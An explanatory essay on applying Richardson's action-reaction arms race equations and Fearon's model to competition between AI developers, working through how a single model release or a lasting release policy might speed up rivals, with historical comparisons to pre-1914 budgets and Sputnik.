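# Action-reaction arms race models applied to AI releases

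## Why arms race models are applied to AI releases

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals, usually states, keep adding to their weapons because each wants to match or outdo the others. An action-reaction model describes this, often in equations, by making each rival's build-up depend on the other's. For example, one navy orders ten battleships, a second orders eight in response, and this leads the first to order more. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, wrote the best-known model of this kind. People who study AI have applied the idea to companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because these companies also watch one another closely and release new models in quick succession.

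Arms race models are applied to AI releases because the decision to release a model depends partly on how rivals would respond. A release here means making an AI model available to people outside the developer, whether to everyone or to a limited group. Suppose a developer has a strong new model and thinks that AI is already advancing too fast to be safe. Releasing the model would bring in users and money, but it might also make rivals go faster, which would worsen the problem the developer is worried about. If rivals would not go faster, holding the model back would give up those users and that money without slowing anyone down. The developer cannot tell how rivals would react by examining its own model.

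Developers have begun to discuss this openly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. It also reported a growing view in the industry that no single company could risk slowing down alone. Soon afterwards, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

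### What it means to advance the frontier

The capability frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached at a given date. The usual evidence that a company has advanced it is benchmark scores, which are results on standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why the company left most of its capabilities research unpublished: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic gave a similar reason for not releasing its first Claude model to the public in 2022. Its concern was how fast the whole field progresses, which depends on every developer, while a benchmark score only measures the level a model has reached.

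People soon disputed how far the concern limited Anthropic's own releases. A commenter in the forum thread *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front, but not at the very front, so as not to accelerate the race. The same commenter was puzzled that Claude had apparently come out ahead of every public model, and wondered whether other companies had something better in private. This matters for the definition because the frontier includes models that nobody outside a company has seen, so a release can leave the frontier where it was and still change what rivals know about it.

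The argument sharpened when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. In the thread *Does Claude-3 push capabilities?* one commenter distinguished the frontier of benchmark scores from the frontier of risk. This commenter thought Claude 3 had advanced only the first, because it beat other models on certain benchmarks but barely changed the probability of a catastrophe. Another suggested that Claude 3 might push OpenAI to release its next model sooner. Anthropic seems not to have thought it was bound to stay behind. In a later thread, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reported asking the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. The commenter said the company answered no and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead when it came out. Both this account and the employee's remark about the front of the pack are one person's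 report of a private exchange, and neither is a company policy.

The most careful treatment from that time is *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* (Riggs, 2024), which proposed dropping the phrase "race dynamics" because it lumped several mechanisms together. Riggs asked instead what OpenAI would do differently because of Claude 3, such as testing its models less before release or moving people and computing power from safety research to capabilities research. Riggs counted only advances particular to Claude 3, since rivals had already seen Google's published evaluations of its Gemini Ultra model. Riggs thought it unlikely that OpenAI would release its next model any sooner, and guessed that whatever OpenAI might learn from Claude 3 would bring advanced AI forward by three months at worst. Riggs conceded that OpenAI's staff were the people who could say whether Claude 3 contained anything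 new to them.

Together these exchanges suggest a definition based on effect, in which a release advances the frontier if it makes rivals develop new capability faster than they otherwise would have. None of the participants wrote the definition in quite this form. Anthropic raised the concern about rate, and Riggs made the comparison with what would have happened without the release.

The two definitions can disagree. A model may top every benchmark and change nothing because rivals already have its equal in-house. A model with middling scores may set off a scramble because it costs a tenth as much to run, or because it shows that a doubtful method works. The effect-based definition fits the cautious developer's question much better, but applying it is far harder than looking up a score. It requires comparing what happens with the release to what happens without it, and only one of these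 can be observed. Estimating the other requires an account of what rivals notice, how strongly they respond and what they were going to do anyway, which action-reaction models attempt to provide.

### Timing, pace and other forms of reaction

"Faster" can mean two things, as a hypothetical example shows. Developer B finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in September, after six months of testing and product work. Its next model is due the following September. In April, developer A releases a strong model.

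B might respond by moving its release from September to June. The public then gets B's model three months early, but B had the model in March either way. If its next model still arrives on the original date, B is developing new capability no faster than before. This is a timing reaction, which changes only when B releases finished work. B might instead keep the September date but buy more chips, hire more researchers and finish its next model in March of the following year, six months ahead of plan. This is a pace reaction, which changes how fast B develops new capability. Only the pace reaction advances the frontier in the effect-based sense.

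Outsiders mostly see only release dates, so they find it hard to tell a timing reaction from a pace reaction. A cluster of releases in one month may mean that several companies have sped up their research, or that each already had a model ready and did not want to be last. A timing reaction can also turn into a pace reaction later. If a company releases a model three months earlier, it gets revenue sooner, which pays for more chips, and other developers can study the model three months sooner.

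Changing a release date in response to a rival may be dangerous even when it doesn't change the pace of development. Riggs argued that if OpenAI released its next model three months early, it would probably save the time on safety evaluation and product testing. It was unlikely to cut training, because the new model had to beat Claude 3. Riggs worried less about this model than about the precedent, since a company that gets used to short evaluations may keep them short when its models are more dangerous.

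Rivals may also react by weakening their safeguards. Some companies judge a model's risk by comparing it with what competitors already offer, reasoning that one more risky model adds little risk if the public can already get another. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, warns that this practice could erode standards across the industry. One defector could lead many companies to lower their protections at once, or standards could slip in small steps that nobody notices until they have added up.

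Spending and hiring are slower forms of reaction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that a company building frontier models is "bidding things up" for chips and researchers, though he thought much of this would have happened anyway. A release can also redirect a rival's research without changing the rival's budget, if it shows which of several uncertain methods is worth the effort. Companies can also react by doing more safety work, which a model that counts only capability would leave out. Amodei described how companies came to compete over safety research once it helped them recruit, and Riggs credited Anthropic's place near the front with drawing more effort into safety at OpenAI.

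### How developers resemble arming states, and how they differ

AI developers resemble rivals in an arms race because each side's position depends on what the other has. Customers compare a developer's model with the others on sale, much as a navy compares its fleet with the one it may have to fight. In both settings, a party that slows down alone may fall behind, and the July Axios report took its headline from this predicament. Building takes months or years in both, so each side must commit money before it knows what the other will have. Each side also hides much of its work, which may be a bigger problem in AI than in weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* pointed out in 2022 that software capabilities may be harder to verify than traditional military technology.

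AI releases differ from military build-ups first in how they are funded. Taxpayers pay for warships, and the burden on them is one of the things that slow an arms race. AI developers sell access to what they build. Riggs noted that releasing Claude 3 would bring Anthropic resources, partly out of OpenAI's profits and partly through a higher valuation from investors. Funding therefore limits an AI build-up less than a military one, although training costs come before the revenue and investors can lose patience. Revenue also gives developers a reason to build that has nothing to do with rivals, which makes it harder to tell how much of the building is a reaction to them.

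The simplest arms race models have two sides, but AI has at least half a dozen serious developers in the United States and China. When one speeds up, it may be reacting to several recent releases. The developers also have unequal resources. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, put Anthropic's spending on computing power in 2025 at more than ten times that of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The same release may therefore draw different reactions, because a rich rival can buy more chips, while a poor one has more reason to learn what it can from the release itself.

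Perhaps the largest difference is that rivals can learn from a release, though it is a difference of degree. Weapons programmes leak too, and according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Soviet Union could not have built its atomic bomb so quickly without secrets stolen from the American project. But the Soviets needed spies to get those secrets, whereas anyone with an account can question a released AI model. Developers can also train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns of more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

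Competitors can learn from a release even if the developer keeps its methods secret. OpenAI disclosed little about how it had built o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Arbel and Tokson argue that the release in September 2024 nonetheless showed that the approach could work at scale, and that competitors redirected their efforts towards it as a result. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, four months later. The short interval is consistent with this account, but also with DeepSeek having been well on its way before o1 appeared.

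### Two claims about how rivals react

People who apply arms race reasoning to AI releases tend to rely on two claims, often without separating them.

One claim is that rivals react to the capability they believe the other side has, rather than to what it actually has. If this is right, a faked or flattering demonstration can speed up rivals as much as a real advance, while a powerful model that stays secret will not speed them up, and neither will a release that only confirms what they had assumed. The AI expert Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that "the perception of AI prowess may be just as important as having such capabilities", because AI advances are easy to fake and other countries may spend heavily to copy something that does not exist. A mistaken belief has prompted an enormous reaction at least once before. Scientists such as Leo Szilard pressed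 for an American atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. Actual capability can also matter regardless of what anyone believes about it, because a better product takes customers and reduces a rival's revenue.

The other claim is that a single move by one party can be to blame for an escalation. Amodei, for example, called the excitement over ChatGPT a "starting gun" for Chinese developers. Blaming a release in this way implies that without it the escalation would have been smaller, come later, or not happened at all. This is again a comparison with a history that did not happen, and it quickly becomes uncertain. Amodei himself said that much of the bidding for chips and staff would have taken place anyway. The two claims are also connected, because if rivals react to what they believe, a release's share of the blame depends on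 what they believed before it.

### The objection to the word "race"

Some critics think it is a mistake to describe AI competition as an arms race. The American law professors Arbel and Tokson mainly criticize the idea of a race between the United States and China, which US officials have used to justify loosening safety rules, but most of their arguments also apply to companies. They argue that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line. Knowledge leaks so easily that a leader's advances often help competitors advance too. Being first also brings little lasting advantage, because AI products have few network effects (where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone network does), customers switch between models based on cost and convenience, and the ranking of leading developers changes from month to month.

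Arbel and Tokson admit exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, which they attribute to industrial capacity and manufacturing know-how that nobody can learn from a published paper. An AI system able to improve itself might also give its owner a compounding advantage. They doubt that it would last, since they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but much of their case against a decisive lead depends on this forecast.

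Their objections weaken the comparison to a running race more than they weaken action-reaction models. Arms races between states rarely had a finish line either, and Richardson's equations don't include one. If the leader gains no lasting advantage, racing may be unwise, but rivals may still respond to each other. Their point about leaking knowledge describes a strong reaction. They write, "The faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will develop comparable systems", and say the same holds in reverse. They also suggest that talk of a race may cause one, as each side sees the other's investment as a threat and responds to it. This claim concerns perceived capability and intentions, which an action-reaction model can include.

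The models would lose credibility if evidence showed that developers hardly respond to one another and would build at much the same speed without rivals, for revenue and scientific ambition.

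## Richardson's equations and the effect of one release

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was a meteorologist known for a method of forecasting the weather by calculation. A Quaker and pacifist, he drove ambulances for a French infantry division in the First World War, and in those years he began to write equations for the causes of war. He started from the assumption that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity grows depends on the opposing nation's current activity, according to the entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry* in MacTutor, an online history of mathematics archive. Richardson left the British Meteorological Office in 1920 because it had become part of the Air Ministry, and he retired in 1940 to study war full-time. The equations reached a wide audience only in 1960, when his book *Arms and Insecurity* was published posthumously.

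Richardson's work on the weather shaped how he thought about war. Weather follows physical laws, even though it looks random to anyone who doesn't know them. According to Anatol Rapoport's encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, Richardson treated the behaviour of nations in the same way. He left ultimatums, alliances and territorial claims out of his equations and kept a few pressures that he thought acted on every nation. The equations describe, in his words, "what people would do if they did not stop to think".

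### The three terms

In Richardson's model, two rivals, X and Y, have x and y units of arms. The equation for X adds up three influences on how fast x changes.

Fear of the other side makes X build faster the more arms Y has. X's reaction coefficient, k, is the amount that each unit of Y's arms adds to X's rate of building. If k is 0.5 a year and Y has 10 warships, Y's fleet adds 5 ships a year to X's building. Real governments have sometimes followed rules of this kind. Britain before 1914, for example, aimed to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined (Smith 2020, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*).

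X's building also depends on the burden of its existing arms, which Richardson called fatigue. Ships need crews and repairs, and taxpayers complain. Each unit X already has slows its building by *a*, the restraint coefficient. If *a* is 0.2 per year and X has 10 ships, fatigue reduces its building by 2 ships per year.

The last term is g, the independent drive, which covers everything that would make X build even if neither side had any arms, such as grievances and ambitions. It can be negative if X is content and well disposed towards Y. If g is 1 ship a year, X in this example builds 5 − 2 + 1 = 4 ships a year.

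Y has an equation of the same form, with its own reaction coefficient l, restraint coefficient b and independent drive h. Writing dx/dt for the rate at which x changes, the pair is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

### When a race settles and when it runs away

X stops building when the three terms cancel, which happens when x equals (ky + g)/a. This is the level X wants, given what Y has. Y wants (lx + h)/b. The race is in equilibrium when both sides have what they want at the same time, and solving the two equations together gives

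x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl).

The two sides get there only if they restrain themselves more strongly than they respond to each other. Suppose Y permanently adds one unit. X then wants k/a more units. Once X has them, Y wants l/b more for each of those, so a full round of reaction turns one extra unit into kl/ab extra units. With positive restraint coefficients, the race is stable when ab is greater than kl, because each round adds less than the one before and the build-up dies down. When ab is less than kl, each round adds more and the build-up never ends.

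The independent drives g and h do not appear in this condition, so they affect the levels at which the two sides settle in a stable race, but not whether the race is stable. Rapoport thought this result more interesting than Richardson's attempts to fit the equations to history, because it means that a change of mood between two nations cannot by itself make an unstable system stable.

### One release in a stable race

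A small example shows the difference between a single release and a lasting policy of faster releases. For now, x and y stand for the strength of two AI developers' models, and a release is a sudden rise in x. The numbers are made up, and time is measured in years if the coefficients are rates per year.

If both reaction coefficients are 0.5 and all the restraint coefficients and independent drives are 1, each side wants 1 unit plus half of what the other has. Both sides are satisfied when each has 2 units. The race is stable because an extra unit on one side leads the other to add 0.5, which leads the first to want only 0.25 more in response.

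Now X jumps from 2 to 3. Y starts to build at a rate of 0.5, because it faces one more unit than before. But X now has more than it wants, and its own burden starts to pull it back down at a rate of 1. Y is therefore reacting to a lead that is already shrinking. At time t after the jump, Y's level is above 2 by

½(e^(−0.5t) − e^(−1.5t)),

which reaches its highest value, about 0.19, when t is about 1.1. After 5 time units both sides are within about 0.04 of where they started. X raised its level by half, and Y's level never rose by as much as a tenth.

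Suppose instead that X's independent drive rises from 1 to 2 and stays there, as it might if a developer decided to release stronger models at shorter intervals. X immediately wants one more unit. Y responds with half a unit, X answers that with a quarter of a unit, and so on. X's increases add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., or about 1.33, and Y's add up to half of that, about 0.67. The race settles at 3.33 for X and 2.67 for Y, and stays there as long as the policy lasts.

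Y's lasting rise is about three and a half times as large as the temporary peak after the single jump. Raising g by 1 has the same effect as repeating the jump in every time unit, spread out evenly. In a stable race, a developer that worries about speeding up its rivals should therefore worry much more about its release policy than about any one model. But if rivals take a single release as a sign that the developer has changed its policy, they may respond as they would to the lasting change.

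### One release in a runaway race

If both reaction coefficients rise to 1.2 and nothing else changes, each side wants 1 unit plus 1.2 times what the other has. No two positive numbers can satisfy both sides, and the equilibrium formula gives −5 for each. If both start at 2, each side's level follows 7e^(0.2t) − 5, growing at a rate of 1.4 at first and then increasingly fast.

X makes the same jump from 2 to 3. The gap between the two sides closes quickly, because Y now builds at a rate of 2.6 and X at only 0.4, and after one time unit only about a ninth of it remains. But the jump also raises the combined total, which grows faster the higher it is. Each side therefore reaches 50 units after just under 10.0 time units, instead of about 10.3 without the jump, and the whole race runs about 0.34 time units ahead. The jump increases the distance between the combined total and its equilibrium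 of −10 from 14 to 15, which at a growth rate of 0.2 would otherwise take ln(15/14)/0.2, or about 0.34 time units.

The same result can sound more alarming. After 10 time units, X's jump of 1 unit has left each side with about 3.7 units more than it would otherwise have had. Both descriptions are correct, but the jump did not create the race or raise its growth rate, and most of the build-up would have happened without it. In AI terms, a release in a runaway race makes every later model arrive earlier by a fixed amount of time. How much that matters depends on how valuable the lost time would have been for safety work.

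Here too, a lasting policy has a larger effect than a single release. If X's independent drive rises permanently from 1 to 2, the race eventually runs about 1.5 time units ahead of where it would have been, but it still grows at the same rate of 0.2. That rate depends only on the reaction and restraint coefficients. To change it, a developer would have to make rivals less responsive or building more burdensome, and holding back its own models does neither directly.

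A single jump can start a race in one situation. Keep the reaction coefficients at 1.2, but set both independent drives to −0.4, so that each side would rather not build. The equilibrium is then 2 units each, and it is unstable. If both sides start at 1.9, they drift down towards disarmament, but if X jumps by 1 from there, the combined total rises above 4 and both sides end up building without limit. Richardson took this possibility seriously because two contented nations could end up in a race without either having meant any harm. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* quote him as saying that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

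The tipping case probably does not apply to AI capability. Developers earn money from better models and would build them even without rivals, so their independent drive is almost certainly positive. The tipping case may apply to things developers would rather not do, such as cutting safety tests short. If each developer tests thoroughly only because the others do, one company's early release could start a decline in testing that would not have begun otherwise.

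### Richardson's test on the years before 1914

Richardson tried his equations on the military budgets of two European alliances from 1909 to 1913, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The lecture notes reproduce each country's budget, and the table below totals them by alliance, in millions of pounds.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Total | Total minus 194 |
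|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | 5.2 |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 10.8 |
| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 20.9 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 44.7 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 95.0 |

The alliances were of similar size, so Richardson assumed that they had the same reaction coefficient, k, and restraint coefficient, a. Adding the two equations then gives a single equation in which the yearly change in total spending equals (k − a) times the total, plus a constant. If this is right, a graph of the yearly change against the total should be a straight line with a slope of k − a.

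Five years of budgets give four yearly increases of 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million pounds. Plotted against spending, these increases lie very close to a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. The slope is positive, so k is larger than a and the race was a runaway one. The line crosses zero at about £194 million, the level at which spending would have stayed constant. The last column of the table shows that the amount above £194 million roughly doubled every year.

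Richardson explained this threshold with a change he had already made to the meaning of x. *The Arms Race of 1909–13* (Richardson 1938) defined x as threats minus co-operation, where co-operation included trade, travel and correspondence between the two groups. x is therefore negative when two nations co-operate more than they threaten each other. The goodwill between the alliances would have offset about £194 million of military spending, and in 1909 they spent £199 million. In Rapoport's summary, Richardson concluded that slightly lower armaments or a little more trade might have pushed Europe towards union instead of war.

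Four points are weak support for that conclusion. According to Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016), Richardson was amazed at what he called the "marvelously good fit" and said that he had looked for a simple mistake and found none. Rapoport was less impressed, because the theory has many adjustable numbers and there are few data. Two of the points are also close together at the low end, so the slope depends heavily on the last two years.

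A bigger problem is that the test does not show that either side reacted to the other. The slope gives only the difference between k and a. Two alliances that ignored each other could have produced the same line if each one's military spending drove its own further growth. Smith makes the general point that exponential growth can come from pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry with political influence, or from both countries responding to a third. The separate budgets also look less regular than the total. German spending fell slightly in 1910 and was still below its 1909 level in 1911, while France and Russia were spending more each year. German spending then jumped by £27 million in 1913, more than half of that year's total increase. This might have been a delayed reaction to France and Russia, but it is impossible to tell from the combined total.

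A smooth exponential curve in the combined spending of AI developers would likewise not prove that they are in a race. Later arms race researchers had longer data series and better statistical methods, but still found it hard to separate reaction from growth that would have happened anyway.

### What x would measure in AI

Smith argues that the equations are widely used because Richardson never said exactly what their symbols referred to. The symbols can stand for warships, budgets or feelings of hostility, but nobody can test the equations without first deciding what x and y are. The choice matters just as much for AI, and each obvious candidate has problems.

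Capability is the natural choice for x, and the worked examples used it. But a developer has both released and internal capability. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of competition between AI firms, separates the two by assuming that a firm's internal capability becomes observable, and begins to generate profits and risk, only after a delay. If x is internal capability, a release does not raise x, because the developer already had the model, and only changes what rivals can see. If x is released capability, x jumps at the release, but the developer did the work months earlier.

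A more serious difficulty is that capability rarely falls. In the stable example, the jump faded because X drifted back from 3 to 2. A navy can do this by scrapping ships. A developer may withdraw its best model from sale, but it still knows how to build it, and rivals keep whatever they have learned from it. If nothing ever reduces capability, the restraint coefficients are zero, so ab is zero and the condition for a stable race fails however weakly the rivals react. This result tells us very little about AI, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the reaction.

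One way around this is to measure advantage instead of capability. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model attackers and defenders who both use AI and whose capabilities grow in response to each other. In their model, a defender's ability to detect attacks loses value as the attacker improves, and the defender has to restore it each time. A commercial lead may work the same way, since a model that was the best available in January can be ordinary by December without having changed. The drawback is that advantage is relative, so one side's gain is the other's loss, and the two sides' advantages cannot both grow without limit.

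Spending fits the equations better, because Richardson's own data were yearly budgets and a developer can cut its budget for chips and researchers. Capability is then what the spending builds up over time. Suppose that in the stable example X spends more for a while, as in the jump, and each unit of spending yields one unit of capability. Y's extra spending fades to nothing, but by then it has added about 0.67 units of capability, which Y keeps. Y was already adding 2 units per time unit, so all its later models arrive about a third of a time unit earlier. Under the lasting policy, Y spends 2.67 instead of 2 and develops new capability a third faster for as long as the policy continues.

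Spending is an awkward measure of a release because rivals react to the model that X puts out and may know little about what it cost. Smith points out that military spending is an input, and that countries get different amounts of capability from the same spending. Spending may track capability even less closely in AI, where a developer that finds a cheaper method can improve its model without spending more.

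### Reacting to the gap

Richardson also considered rivals who react to the difference between the two sides instead of the other side's total. X's fear term ky then becomes K(y − x), where K is the strength of its rivalry. X therefore builds faster when it is behind and more slowly when it is ahead.

This version is stable whenever there is some restraint, no matter how intense the rivalry. With equal coefficients on both sides, the strength of the rivalry doesn't affect the combined total, because rivalry slows the leader by as much as it speeds up the laggard. With the restraint coefficient and independent drives from the earlier examples, both sides settle at 1, the level each would reach if the other didn't exist. Richardson rejected this version as an adequate description of nations because arms races do happen, though he was sure that rivalry had some effect.

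A model in which rivals respond to the gap between them may describe AI developers better than it described nations. Customers compare AI models, so developers have an obvious reason to care about the gap. If they mainly want to keep up, a strong release would make the others hurry only until they caught up. But rivalry adds nothing to the total only if the leader eases off, and a company that is ahead often has good reasons to press on. If laggards speed up and leaders don't slow down, the rivalry adds to the total.

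### Restraint, independent drive and the number of rivals

Richardson's restraint term stood for people's weariness of paying for arms. Smith notes that the same equation results if the term measures how quickly a country adjusts to the level of arms it wants, or if it measures bureaucratic inertia. In AI, the closest thing to this weariness is the cost of chips, electricity and staff, along with the patience of investors. Testing models before release, and laws that require it, also slow a developer down, but the term ax requires a burden that increases as the developer grows, and the burden of testing may not.

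Revenue lowers the restraint coefficient. If each unit of building brings in more than it costs, the coefficient turns negative, and a developer grows exponentially even without rivals. This may be the most important way AI departs from the model, because very fast growth would then not be evidence of a race. The independent drive, which covers scientific ambition and customer demand, is probably large.

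Richardson also found that three nations can be unstable together even when each pair of them would be stable alone. If every reaction coefficient is 0.6 and every restraint coefficient is 1, two nations reach a stable level, because each wants only 0.6 units more for every extra unit the other has. With three nations, each faces two rivals and wants 1.2 units more if both add one, so the buildup grows without limit. With six equal developers, the reaction coefficient for each pair would have to be below 0.2 to keep the race stable. This assumes that a developer responds to the sum of what its rivals have. If it responds only to the strongest of them, adding more developers makes much less difference.

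Finally, a constant reaction coefficient means that a side never gives up, however far behind it falls. A version of the equations that Richardson published in 1939 allows a side to give way. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, explained that this version includes terms for "submissiveness" because nations hold arms in peacetime partly to overawe their enemies. A small AI developer that can't match the leaders' spending might likewise respond to a rival's release by leaving the frontier race, and turn to cheaper models or a particular kind of customer, instead of speeding up. Richardson also warned that it was "a caricature" to treat large groups as if they obeyed differential equations.

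### Delays

In Richardson's equations each side reacts at once, although building warships or data centres takes years. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied what happens when the influences act only after a delay, written τ:

dx/dt = k·y(t − τ) − a·x(t − τ) + g,

with the matching equation for Y. A race that would be stable without the delay stays stable only if τ is below

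π[(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4(ab − kl))] / 4(ab − kl).

For the stable example above, this limit is about 1.05 time units. Hill had earlier put it three times as high, which Faria and Martynyuk attribute to a minor mistake.

Beyond the limit, the two sides overshoot. Suppose X has more than it wants. It cuts back, but because it relies on an old figure, it keeps cutting after it has reached the right level and ends up with too little. Y makes the opposite mistake, and the two take turns being ahead, by a larger amount each time. Faria and Martynyuk conclude that there is a reaction time beyond which peace is impossible, even if both sides want it.

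This conclusion depends heavily on their equations making X respond late to its own arms as well as to Y's. If X responds late only to Y, a race with ab greater than kl remains stable however long the delay. Each round of reaction is still smaller than the last by the same factor, but takes longer to arrive. The overshooting happens because a side is slow to correct itself. Some delay of this kind is realistic, because a developer knows its own spending immediately but may have signed contracts for chips and buildings years in advance. On this account, long contracts for computing power would destabilize AI competition more than slow news about rivals would.

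A delay also makes the effect of a release harder to see. If a rival decides within a week of a release to spend more, but needs 18 months to build the data centre, several other releases will have come out before its new capability appears, and an outsider could attribute that capability to any of them.

### The objection that nobody makes a choice

In *Arming and Arms Races* (2011), the political scientist James Fearon raised the more basic objection that the states in Richardson's model react automatically and never decide how much to build or whether to attack. This is an odd feature when the equations are applied to a developer deciding whether to release an AI model. They can show what follows if it releases, but they assume that its rivals will respond in the same way however the situation changes.

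Economists have partly answered this. Smith notes that Michael Intriligator derived equations like Richardson's from the strategies of two sides each trying to do as well as possible in a nuclear war, so reactions that look automatic can result from deliberate choices. But the reaction coefficients then depend on what each nation or company wants and expects, and they may change as soon as either of those does. A coefficient estimated from past releases could therefore be a poor guide to the next one.

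Fearon's model makes the choices explicit. In each period, two states decide whether to build one unit of arms and then, after seeing what the other did, whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender. If attacking is profitable enough and building is cheap enough, both states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms, each stops at 1 unit. If it needs one and a half times, each stops at 3, and if it needs 1.1 times, each stops at 11. As m approaches 1, the stopping level rises without limit, and when m is exactly 1 they never stop.

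Fearon's model produces a race that ends even though arms never decrease, which Richardson's equations cannot do without restraint. In that respect it fits AI capability better. It also gives a different answer about the effect of a single move. If an attacker needs one and a half times the defender's arms, then at 5 units against 4, one more unit would let the leader attack and win. The state that is behind will therefore almost certainly build, provided that building is cheap or the states care enough about the future. At 11 against 10, one more unit would not let the leader win, and neither side builds. In Richardson's model, the one-unit lead would produce the same extra reaction in both cases. In Fearon's, a move matters when it brings the other side close to a defeat that it can still prevent.

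AI developers do not invade each other, so applying Fearon's model to releases requires an equivalent of a successful attack. The nearest might be a lead large enough to take most of the market, or to use AI to improve AI faster than anyone could catch up. If such a lead is possible, rivals should respond strongly to a release that seems to bring it within reach and hardly at all to most other releases. If it is not possible, developers lose the reason to build that they have in Fearon's model, and any reaction to each other's releases would need another explanation, such as lost customers.

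The stopping level also rises with the amount one side can build before the other notices. If a state can add several units in secret, its rival needs a larger stock to be safe from a surprise. By the same reasoning, a developer that could train a far stronger model in secret would give its rivals reason to keep building even while it released nothing.

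## Reaction to a visible demonstration: Sputnik and DeepSeek R1

In Richardson's equations, each side reacts to what the other has, but real rivals can only react to what they know about. They often learn of a capability all at once, when the other side tests a weapon, launches a rocket or releases a model. Surprise is the difference between what such a demonstration shows and what the observer believed just before it. If an observer's beliefs change only when a rival demonstrates something, the reaction starts on the date of the demonstration and its size depends on the surprise, even if the capability had grown steadily for years.

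In a made-up example, X's capability grows by 10 units a year. Y sees it in year 1 and again in year 5, and assumes in between that it has not changed. Y's reaction coefficient is 0.5, so each unit of capability Y believes X has adds half a unit to what Y builds each year.

| Year | X's capability | What Y believes | Surprise | Y's building in response | Y's building if it knew the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
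| 1 | 10 | 10 | – | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | – | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | – | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | – | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

In year 5, X's capability rises by a quarter, but Y's building jumps to five times what it was. Someone who watched only Y would think X had made a leap, but the demonstration only raises Y's building to the rate it would have reached anyway. Over the five years, Y builds 45 units in response to X, compared with 75 if it had known X's true capability throughout, so secrecy reduces the total reaction in this example. This result assumes that Y responds in proportion to what it sees. If a shock leads people to infer more capability than they have seen, or to spend out of fear, a sudden display after years of secrecy could produce a larger reaction than openness would have.

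The same event can also surprise observers by different amounts. If Y had expected X to grow by 8 units a year, it would have believed that X had 42 units by year 5, and the demonstration would have surprised it by only 8. If it had expected 15 a year, it would have believed X had 70, and the demonstration would have been a relief. Intelligence agencies, legislators and investors seldom start from the same belief, so the size of a reaction depends on who was surprised and what they control.

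### What Eisenhower's government knew before Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. According to NASA, it had passed over the United States twice before Radio Moscow announced it. The 83.6-kilogram metal sphere could do little except send out a radio signal. The rocket mattered more, because it was a version of the intercontinental missile that the Soviet Union had first flown successfully on 21 August.

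American intelligence had expected Sputnik's launch. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, traced the CIA's warnings over the two years before it. Estimates of when the Soviet Union would be able to launch a satellite ranged from late 1956 to 1958. In a national estimate of March 1957, American intelligence judged that the Soviets would probably make a major effort to be first and could launch a satellite that year. Soviet scientists talked about their plans at conferences, and according to a July 1957 report, one told a colleague that the launch would come in September or October.

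The CIA did not know Sputnik's launch date, and a report it published on 30 September left the impression that no launch was imminent. In a 1958 review, the agency also admitted that it had estimated the Soviets' ability to launch a satellite but had never predicted that they would.

President Eisenhower discussed the launch with his senior advisers on 10 October. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1957), Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, said the launch had not been a surprise, but Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the Soviets had shown more skill in long-range rocketry than the government had credited them with. In the terms of the example above, the government's surprise was close to zero for the satellite and somewhat larger for the rocket.

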